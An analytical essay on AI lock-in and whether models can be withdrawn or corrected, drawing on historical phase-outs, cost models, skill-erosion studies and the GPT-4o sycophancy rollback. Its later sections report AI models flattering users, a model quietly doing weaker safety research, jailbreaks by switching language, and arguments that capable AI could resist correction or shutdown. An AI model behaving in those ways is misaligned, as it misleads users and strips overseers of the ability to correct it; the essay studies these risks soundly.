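The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to an early typewriter whose metal arms jammed if a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Its inventor rearranged the letters to reduce the jams. When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on QWERTY machines. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s newer designs had largely solved the jamming problem, but manufacturers were settling on QWERTY anyway.

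David gave three reasons. A typist's skill has to match the machine, each new user makes the system more useful to others, and retraining people is expensive. Altering a typewriter cost less, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

David also thought QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard designed by August Dvorak appeared to pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They explained the Navy study's flaws in a shorter article, *Typing Errors* (1996), in *Reason* magazine.

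The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose by 75%. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while it compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hid much of that group's progress. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

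A later test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, was better designed. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then kept practising alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

David's argument holds in a weaker form. Liebowitz and Margolis cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, while Donald Norman, a design specialist, told Puffert it was about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours and then saves 5% of typing time, a typist has to type for 2,000 hours to recover the time. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about eight years. Staying with QWERTY is therefore sensible for most people who already know it, even if another layout is slightly better.

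The history of the QWERTY keyboard is less settled. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists using rival machines also won contests, but Puffert points out that they never answered David's argument about typing lessons. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was close to the best solution available in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem. This fits David's view that a sensible choice can persist after the reason for it is gone.

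Other evidence suggests that lock-in to a worse product is rare. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 laboratory study by Hossain and Morgan, who found no such lock-in. But people in a laboratory market probably don't have to give up a skill that takes 100 hours to relearn. The QWERTY dispute is therefore a good reason to take the difficulty of switching seriously, though it gives little reason to think that markets often keep a much worse technology.

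### How governments removed embedded technologies

The withdrawal of a dangerous AI model is closer to cases in which a government decided to end the use of a widely used technology than to the case of QWERTY, which nobody ordered typists to give up.

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency required larger petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to new cars. Blood tests later showed lead levels falling as people used less leaded petrol, which strengthened the case for a faster phase-out. In 1985 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% by the start of 1986. It estimated that this would cost roughly $600 million that year, and let refiners trade allowances so that those who could adapt cheaply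 went first. A full ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 23 years after the first rule. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The removal of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, was faster. Manufacturers used them in fridges, foam and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments set end dates of 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones, with limited exemptions. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps developing countries switch, though not all of that was for CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs,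 and they could sell the replacements.

The US effort to remove equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE has gone less smoothly. Officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks. A 2020 law told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse telecoms companies for removing and replacing it. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The agency could at first cover only about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

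In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC began distributing the money on 8 May 2025 and gave most companies a year to finish. By mid-June 2026, more than six years after the law, companies had certified 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete. Only 13 were complete in the previous report, in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding and the approaching deadline probably both helped, although some companies may have finished well before they certified.

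Companies also had problems that money didn't solve. In the latest status updates, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share in the previous report. About 15% mentioned a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather, and 11% delays over permits or access to sites. Most companies that had not finished got extensions, and the FCC had recently granted more as of September, according to *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026).

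Taking equipment out of service also doesn't establish where it ends up. One provider in Utah couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, Law360 reports in *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. A congressional investigation also found that Chinese telecoms companies had kept footholds in US networks despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

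### A removal that stalled for decades

British railways kept using small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from the small wagons, contrary to the historian Van Vleck's argument that they suited customers who wanted small deliveries.

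Many of the wagons belonged to coal mines and other private owners. The railways had to carry these wagons or compensate the owners, and would save little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. No single railway could therefore profit from the change. Replacement followed only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

High cost can block a removal even when one owner controls the whole system. Spain's railway tracks are wider than France's, which makes cross-border traffic more expensive, but the estimated $5 billion cost deterred Spain from converting all of them. Independent railways in North America, however, moved to a common track width fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. Companies can coordinate without a government takeover if they all gain enough from it.

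### What helped and what didn't

| | Leaded petrol in the US | CFCs | Huawei and ZTE equipment | British coal wagons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working substitute | Yes | For some uses at first, then most | Yes, but often delivered late | Yes |
| Few companies to control | Few makers of the lead additive, many refiners | Yes | Few makers, many telecoms companies | No |
| Dated deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many extensions | No |
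| Payment to those who bear the cost | Little | Yes, for developing countries | Partial, then full for most | No |
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Mostly a feared risk | Higher costs only |

All four cases had a working substitute, including the one that stalled, so a substitute may be necessary but clearly isn't enough. Payment mattered most for the Huawei equipment, where small companies had to bear a large cost for national security. It mattered less for petrol, because refiners could pass a modest cost on to drivers. Visible harm helped governments agree on CFCs, but the US removed Huawei equipment without waiting for a disaster.

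A deadline seems to work best when people can meet it. The 1996 deadline for CFCs came after years of work on replacements, while the Huawei deadline couldn't make replacement equipment arrive sooner. Four cases are too few to separate these factors, and famous removals are not a random sample, since countries may have abandoned many other attempts that no one documented.

The coal wagons also complicate Collingridge's preference for small units. Each wagon was cheap and easy to replace, but the wagons had many owners, which made it hard to replace them all. Small units help if one body can decide for all of them, or if each owner gains by acting alone.

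### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI models are easier to replace than any of these technologies. AI customers have to choose again whenever a provider retires a version, often after a year or so, whereas the buyers Arthur describes choose only once. Customers can usually switch to the successor by changing the model name in their code, without having to climb a phone mast, wait for a permit or ship a new part.

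Switching AI models also takes less relearning than switching keyboard layouts. People can give most models instructions in ordinary language, so much of what they learned on one carries over to the next, even if some prompts need rewriting. Many companies already use models from several providers, so one provider is less likely to win permanently than in Arthur's example. A new provider can also offer low prices to attract its first customers, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect.

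This rapid turnover can help limit harm. Suppose a fault takes three years to discover. A keyboard or railway would still be in use, but a model version that lasted 14 months would already be gone. The provider would still have to check whether later versions had the same fault, but it would have regular opportunities to remove it.

Replacing models every year doesn't show that people could manage without AI. When leaded petrol and CFCs were phased out, drivers kept driving on unleaded petrol and fridges kept cooling with other chemicals. One part changed but the service continued, as it does when customers switch to another model. Giving up all of the most capable models would be more like giving up refrigeration. An equally capable substitute might also be just as dangerous. Many of the replacements for CFCs, for example, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed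 in 2016 to cut those too.

AI is also spreading much faster. Americans had used leaded petrol for about 50 years before the first federal rule on unleaded fuel, whereas more than a billion people now use AI, only four years after ChatGPT's release. A harm that develops slowly could therefore come to light after far more people depend on the technology. But widespread use may also reveal common faults sooner, so fast adoption doesn't always make Collingridge's dilemma worse.

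AI use can cause a loss of skills that has no close parallel in the removal of leaded petrol or telecoms equipment. Leaded petrol didn't erode drivers' skills, and refiners knew how to make fuel without lead. A government can pay for new telecoms equipment, but money can't quickly replace skills that workers never learned because AI did the work.

Published weights are harder to control than chemicals or phone equipment. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC in the atmosphere, and they later traced a large share to eastern China. A copy of a model on a private computer emits nothing that an inspector could measure.

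## When withdrawal stops being a realistic choice

A government can't withdraw copies of a model that its inspectors can't find. But a model can also become impossible to withdraw while every copy sits in its developer's own data centres. Withdrawal can fail at any of three thresholds:

- Physical: people hold copies that nobody with authority over the model can reach.
- Temporal: withdrawing the model takes longer than the harm does.
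- Political or economic: the people in charge could withdraw the model in time but won't bear the cost.

A developer crosses the physical threshold by publishing a model's weights, and it can't cross back.

How quickly a model must be withdrawn depends on the harm. In June 2026, Fable 5 went offline almost nine hours after the government's first call to Anthropic. An attacker who needed three hours would have finished by then, though the shutdown would still have stopped anyone who started the next day. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the fault, which saves time when diagnosis is slow.

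A developer can cross the political threshold without crossing the other two. OpenAI did so in August 2025, when complaints led it to restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT, although it had never published the weights. Six months later it removed the model again, crossing back over the threshold.

### The decision test

Withdrawing a model is worthwhile when

p × A > W

where p is the probability that the model will cause serious harm if it stays in use, A is the harm that withdrawal would avoid, and W is the withdrawal cost. Dividing W by A gives the break-even probability, above which withdrawal pays. Unreachable copies and slow shutdowns reduce A, because some of the harm happens anyway. Dependence on the model raises W.

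Suppose a lender uses a model to read loan applications, and its fraud team suspects that forged documents can fool the model. If the team is right, bad loans will cost $20 million over the next year, and withdrawing the model would avoid the whole loss. The table shows the same suspicion arising at three dates.

| Time since adoption | What the model does | Switching cost | Lost output | Lasting loss | W | Break-even probability |
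|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Summarises applications for staff | $50,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $200,000 | 1% |
| 18 months | Decides small loans | $600,000 | $1.4 million | $0 | $2 million | 10% |
| 4 years | Decides nearly all loans | $3 million | $7 million | $2 million | $12 million | 60% |

If the lender withdraws the model after three months, staff can go back to reading applications the next day. By 18 months, the lender has let some of its loan officers go. After four years, few people remember the old procedure, and other software depends on the model's output. Shu and Wei describe the general process, in which companies redesign their dashboards around a model, cut staff and let the procedures for unusual cases decay. Each step is small and reasonable but makes the original decision harder to reverse.

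The break-even probability rises only if W grows faster than A. If the lender had grown enough that the bad loans would cost $120 million in the fourth year, the break-even probability would be 10%, the same as at 18 months. W can also fall, for example when a rival releases a model that needs little adaptation.

Whether the lender withdraws the model also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose that by the fourth year the lender has sold half of its loans to investors, who would take half of the losses. Withdrawing the model would then cost the lender $12 million and save it only $10 million, so it would lose money by acting even if it were certain of the fault. The lender has crossed the political threshold, although it could still switch the model off the same day. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would want the model withdrawn if the probability of the fault were above 60%, and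 would have to force the lender to act or share the cost.

### How a demand for evidence protects a faulty model

As the break-even probability rises, the lender needs stronger evidence before it acts. Suppose the fraud team puts the chance of a fault at 5% before testing. It has a test that 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones fail. One failed test raises the probability of a fault to 30%, and a second, independent failure raises it to 77%.

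After three months, the initial suspicion is enough to justify withdrawal. After 18 months the lender needs one failed test, and only 80% of faulty models would fail it. After four years it needs two failed tests, and only 64% of faulty models would fail both. The lender would keep the other 36%, even if it ran both tests and followed the rule exactly.

The harm also continues during testing. If the lender planned to replace the model in a year anyway, three months of testing would leave only $15 million of losses to avoid. The break-even probability would rise to 80%, so two failed tests would no longer be enough.

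The lender is acting rationally, since at a 30% probability it would be spending $12 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million. Any mistake came earlier, when it expanded the model's role without counting the rise in W. At 18 months, it could have included a rough charge for that rise in its plans. If it saw a 5% chance of having to withdraw the model later, the extra $10 million of W would have added $500,000 in expected cost, which it could have compared with the cost of keeping some loan officers.

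### Hysteresis and the enrichment paradox

The lender's W assumes that its staff can eventually relearn the work. Hysteresis would make this harder, because removing the AI would not by itself restore the skills people lost while using it.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to calculate when withdrawal stops being a realistic choice. In their model, human capability (H) and the share of tasks people delegate to AI (D) change over time, while the AI's capability (K) stays fixed. All three range from 0 to 1.

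Change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The first part of the top equation describes learning. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill to build on. The small number ε means that people with no skill can still learn, but slowly. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. In the bottom equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The remaining Greek letters set how fast these changes happen.

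Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline, about 0.85, the critical capability K*. The name of the paradox comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

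In the equations without random variation, a skilled population that delegates little stays skilled until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulation's earlier collapse, at a K* of 0.85, to random variation. Initial capability probably matters too. The simulated people start at about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. Park and colleagues found elsewhere that the same settings can lead to either outcome, depending on initial capability.

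Their claim about recovery is weaker still. They write that people with no skill left who stopped using AI completely would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of full capability, and that a society might need centuries. But solving their learning equation with the same values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Their sensitivity analysis gives 78 steps for that ε. Ninety-two steps is less than two years if a step is a week, and nearly eight years if it is a month.

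The equations do support a narrower asymmetry. People who have lost their skill won't go back to working unaided by choice while a better AI is available, even though they could have stayed skilled if they had never started delegating. If someone withdrew the AI from everybody, these people would regain their skill, but slowly and with losses along the way.

Park and colleagues also say that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability. In their simulation with K at 0.90, this rule raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92% increase, but that is less than 40% of what people started with. It is also below 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. Reaching that level required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

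### What the data support

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate, β, using studies of school exams, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. They fitted each rate to a single number from one study, so the close match to those numbers is not evidence that the equations are right. In the flying study, 38% of pilots failed a task, which they treated as a 38% loss of skill. For colonoscopy, they used the Polish study, in which a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

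Their larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The learning equation explained 94.6% of the variation with three adjustable numbers, and did better than simpler curves after a penalty for complexity. But they measured internet adoption instead of delegation to AI, and the scores almost entirely predate ChatGPT. The test also took delegation as given, so it couldn't show whether people tip into dependence. Park and colleagues accept that K* is a hypothesis and that current evidence doesn't support the threshold itself.

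Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, also gets hysteresis, but from different assumptions. In this model, people relearn from nothing at a steady rate and copy peers who do better. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect either limit.

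Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, by raising the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 and then lowering it again. The simulation included some random switching between AI and unaided work. People always returned to working unaided when the higher value lasted 15 time units, but always kept relying on AI when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, both periods are around four months. Lambiotte did not fit these numbers to data, so they illustrate how a short price cut could have lasting effects but do not predict how long it would need to last.

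Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, derives a point of no return by explicitly assuming that skills are harder to rebuild when few remain, for instance because the mentors have left. Under the opposite assumption, recovery is smooth. Even with Battu's assumption and example settings, once the AI is gone, capacity recovers unless it has fallen below about 5% of its maximum.

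Battu proposes an experiment that could settle much of this. Researchers would bring some teams to a given level of AI use through steady use and others to the same level by cutting back from heavy use, then give them all unfamiliar tasks without AI. If the teams did equally well, there would be no sign of hysteresis. Until someone runs this test, organisations have little reason to believe in a universal tipping point at 0.85, though they still have good reason to measure how long recovery takes.

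### Combining the indicators

A single readiness score would hide the most serious problem. If the lender scored 90 out of 100 each for software, contracts and backup suppliers but only 10 for trained staff, its average would be 70, even though it would be unable to work without AI.

It is more useful to report each level of withdrawal separately, with its weakest link, its trend and the date of its last real test. The lender's report might look like this:

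| Level of withdrawal | Weakest link | Recovery time in successive tests | Last real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the successor | Prompts that need rewriting | 5, 3, 2 days | 2 months ago |
| Return to an earlier version | The provider has retired it | Not possible | None |
| Change provider | Security review | 20, 30, 45 days | 8 months ago |
| Use weaker models | Accuracy on forged documents | Unknown | None |
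| Work without AI | Too few loan officers | 10, 25 days | 3 years ago |

The date matters because a fallback can disappear while its documentation remains complete. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) calls a fallback "fictional" if the company has dismantled the manual process behind it or let it decay. Shelby counts human oversight as a real safeguard only if the company staffs it, keeps people competent to work without the AI, and has them practise.

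A better AI can leave an organisation less able to catch errors without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example of two organisations that use AI to help check for errors. While the AI works, the organisation with the better AI detects 99.3% of errors and the other detects 86.8%. When the AI fails, the first detects only 21.5% and the second 75%, because the first had less reason to keep its staff in practice. These figures are calculated, but they show how improving the AI can raise W.

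Gan and Gan also explain why a promise to retrain people is not enough. If new training takes four months to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each month, an organisation that needs the equivalent of ten skilled checkers must start with almost 14.

Some regulators already set minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) offers another possible indicator for AI agents, sorting their actions into five classes, R0 to R4, according to what people could restore afterwards. By default, actions in classes R2 to R4 need approval.

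The table below lists the most useful indicators. Where no study or rule sets a value, the figure is illustrative. The borrowed values also need care, because regulators chose them for other purposes.

| Indicator | Source of the figure | Worse when | Value that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from order to last answered request, on every route | Provider's shutdown records | Rising | 24 hours (illustrative) |
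| Time until an agent's last access ends | Revocation drill | Rising | 24 hours (illustrative) |
| People outside the developer's control who hold the weights | Download logs | Rising | One, if that person won't delete the copy |
| Share of software moved only after a model's retirement | Public code, as in Kim's study | Rising | 50% (illustrative; Kim estimated 82%) |
| Rival models already running on the same network | Customer's own records | Falling | Zero, as at the Pentagon in February 2026 |
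| Supplier concentration (HHI) | Regulators' registers | Rising | 1,800, from US merger guidelines |
| Rivals' spare capacity as a share of the demand in exit plans | Regulators' enquiries | Falling | Below 100% (illustrative) |
| Recent practice without AI | Staff records | Falling | The legal minimums in Gan and Gan; elsewhere, one case a month (illustrative) |
| Beginners hired per experienced person who leaves | Payroll records | Falling | Below one for two years (illustrative) |
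| Share of an agent's actions in classes R2 to R4 | Activity logs, sorted as in *Can You Undo It?* | Rising | 10% (illustrative) |
| Break-even probability | W divided by A | Rising | 50% (illustrative); above 100%, no evidence is enough |
| Time since the last real test | Drill records | Rising | One year, the interval between reactor operators' tests |

### Seeing a threshold in advance

One objection is that nobody sees these thresholds until after crossing them, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The lender has no reason to calculate its break-even probability until someone suspects a fault, and by then that probability may already be 60%.

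Rehearsals can show earlier that withdrawal is getting harder. In the lender's report, the time needed to change provider grew by half each time, from 20 to 30 to 45 days. If that continues, the next rehearsal will take about 68 days. A lender that can tolerate only 60 days can see this in time to act, for example by getting a second provider through the security review in advance.

Google used a similar method with Chubby, an internal service that much of its other software relied on. If Chubby had been more reliable than promised in a quarter, engineers deliberately took it down. The outage exposed programs that couldn't work without Chubby soon after developers had made them depend on it.

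Research on ecosystems gives some theoretical support for rehearsals. Park and colleagues cite work showing that a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, and a rehearsal measures recovery directly. But a random shock can push a system past the tipping point before its recovery has slowed much, and Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at K* to random variation.

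Occasional rehearsals measure skill better than they preserve it. Two days of rehearsal a year is less than 1% of working time. In the simulation with K at 0.90, even an AI that failed in 5% of steps, or about 12 working days a year, left final capability at 0.16, compared with 0.13 for an AI that never failed.

Rehearsals also show little about political will, because everyone knows that the model is coming back. The lender's board could partly address this by writing down the probability of harm at which it would withdraw the model, and updating that figure after each rehearsal. If the figure rose from 10% to 60%, the board would see that its growing dependence had made it less willing to withdraw the model, and it would see this before anyone had a faulty model to defend.

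## Whether a model that cannot be withdrawn can still be corrected

A lender that can't do without its loan model may still be able to fix it. A common pessimistic argument about AI is that society can no longer correct AI's mistakes because it can no longer do without AI. That follows only if correcting a model requires withdrawing it.

A model may still be correctable even if its users cannot do without AI altogether, which is level 5 withdrawal. Most corrections need only level 1, which moves users to the provider's next version, or level 2, which moves them back to the previous one. Some corrections leave the faulty version running.

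### Five ways to correct a model

| Route | What the provider changes | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Which requests and answers get through | Examples of the fault | It misses disguised cases or blocks harmless ones |
| New instructions | The standing text added to every conversation | A fault that people can describe in words | The model follows the text only some of the time |
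| Retraining | The weights | A way to score the fault, and time to train and test | Training fixes one fault and causes another |
| Earlier version | The version in use | A sound older version that can still run | The older version has the same fault |
| Successor | The version in use | A new model without the fault | The successor inherits the fault |

Filters and new instructions are usually the quickest corrections because they don't change the weights. But this also leaves the fault in the model, so someone who gets past the filter can still trigger it. All five routes require control over the copies in use, so uncontrolled copies of published weights are as hard to correct as to withdraw.

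Whether to keep a model running during a repair depends on how much harm a quick fix prevents. Suppose a fault does $100,000 of damage a day, retraining takes 20 days, and going without the model costs $50,000 a day. Withdrawing the model for all 20 days costs $1 million. If engineers can add a filter after one day that stops 90% of the damage, keeping the model running costs $290,000. If the filter stops 40%, keeping it running costs $1.24 million, and withdrawal is cheaper. A temporary withdrawal can also give engineers time to build the filter, as when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier.

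### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI used two of these routes in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. The episode lasted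 about five days, and the fault had been live for about three of them before OpenAI made its first change.

The fault came from how OpenAI had trained the update. During training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

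OpenAI's tests before release also missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. That response was poor evidence of safety, since a flattering model is likely to please the people who try it. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

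The rollback succeeded partly because the fault was obvious within a weekend and the previous version was still available. If the fault had taken two years to appear, every version without it might have been gone by then. Restoring the old version also could not reverse any decisions users had already made on the faulty version's advice. Neowin put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million. If one in 100,000 of them acted on a reckless suggestion, that would be 5,000 people.

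### Repairing systems while they run

People repair many systems they can't do without. When lightning damages a power line, automatic switches disconnect it, and electricity can often reach customers by another route. Airlines service their aircraft a few at a time while the rest keep flying. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed its software, and passengers flew on other aircraft.

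These examples refute the general argument, but they also show that repair often depends on being able to withdraw a part. The grid needs switches and spare lines, and the airlines needed other aircraft. With AI, the part might be one model version or one provider's models. A society that relies on AI but could do without any single model is in a similar position to one that relies on air travel but could do without any single type of aircraft. If everyone relied on the same model and nothing could replace it, a serious fault would be much harder to repair.

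In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their approach to safety on society's ability to cope with such faults. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects but spread slowly and stayed under human control. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

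Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. These defences work whichever model wrote the email, which makes them especially useful against open-weight models.

Slow adoption is supposed to give society time to build such defences. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes are costly, and wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption there. By early 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude in the Maven targeting platform. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so this doesn't contradict their forecast, but the exclusion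 leaves out one of the best-documented cases of dependence on a model.

Their own examples also involve withdrawal. They write that a robot that broke traffic laws or stole to fetch paperclips quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". They also credit the threat of losing a licence with restraining self-driving car companies. Cruise, one of those companies, fell behind partly because it lost its licence. Resilience can make withdrawal less urgent and limit how much has to be withdrawn, but the power to withdraw is still necessary.

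*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's unpredictable dangers may justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that internet worms once gave attackers a large advantage, and that defenders responded with safer software and faster patching, without restricting access to computers. But they admit that the transition was painful, that governments have done little to build resilience against AI, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. By their account, then, many of the defences that would make withdrawal less necessary don't exist yet.

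### When repair isn't enough

When nobody knows why a model is doing harm, engineers have no examples for a filter and no description to put in the instructions. Returning to an earlier version can still work, because nobody has to understand the fault first. OpenAI, for example, was still calling its explanation of the flattery an "early assessment" four days after it began the rollback. If no earlier version is known to be sound, switching the model off may be the only way to stop the harm while engineers look for the cause.

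A repair can also depend on the thing that needs repairing. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Viking 1, an American Mars lander designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, its engineers sent an update to manage its ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so nobody could correct the mistake. An AI developer that relied on a model to repair its own faults could likewise be unable to fix them, even after switching the model off, unless people or another model could take over the repair.

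Correction is hardest when the model itself resists it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their research institute, MIRI, gives similar reasoning in *The Problem*. A system that is good at reaching long-term goals finds ways around obstacles, and a change to its goals is an obstacle because the changed system would stop pursuing the old ones. A model much more capable than people could therefore prevent them from correcting it.

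Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail and trying again. MIRI argues that this won't work with a model that could cause human extinction, so developers would have to solve many problems on the "first critical try". Transformer's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares think there might be no warning shot before that try.

This argument supports relying on withdrawal less than it may seem to. MIRI points out that being switched off is an obstacle too, so a model that could block its own repair might also block its own withdrawal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to prevent such models from being built. According to Transformer, they propose that an international authority monitor every group of more than eight of the best AI chips from 2024.

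### Whether there is only one chance

Collier criticized the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *More Was Possible*, and later explained the main disagreement in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to that review. Collier expects a wide range of ability in which AI models outperform human experts but still can't take over the world. A takeover might require new biological weapons, for example, which biologists told Collier would take many slow experiments to develop. While models are in that range, people could find and correct their faults. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, also expects developers to learn a lot from trial and error before the critical try.

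Defenders of the book reply that a correction may work on a weaker model but fail on a stronger one. They quote its account of companies that trained models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users were still getting around such training by asking for forbidden content in Portuguese. *Irretrievability* compares such failures to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. Germany's 1940 invasion happened in steps, but France had no time to rebuild its defences once it saw where the attack was coming from.

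The Portuguese example is good evidence that corrections can fail in new conditions, but much weaker evidence that such a failure would be fatal, since companies survived this one and could train their models again. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, it is at least plausible that models trained with today's methods will keep following instructions even when they have far more freedom to act. Collier would accept that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, but not that disaster is certain. That milder view is better supported, and is still a strong reason to keep the ability to withdraw a model before it can resist.

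Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by models as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect deceit. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker safety research without disclosing it gives some support to both this view and the opposing one. The company found the behaviour and could study it, but the behaviour had affected the kind of research developers need to fix models.

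### Dependence without a faulty model

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI model did what its owner asked. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy, and are needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for human work makes up about 60% of US economic output. If AI did most of that work, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people's interests.

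They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. AI could have a similar effect. Suppose taxes on AI companies grow from 5% of a government's revenue to 60%. Restricting AI would then put more than half of the government's income at risk, and the government would depend much less on the taxes voters pay. It could still order a shutdown if voters wanted one, but it would have a strong reason to refuse.

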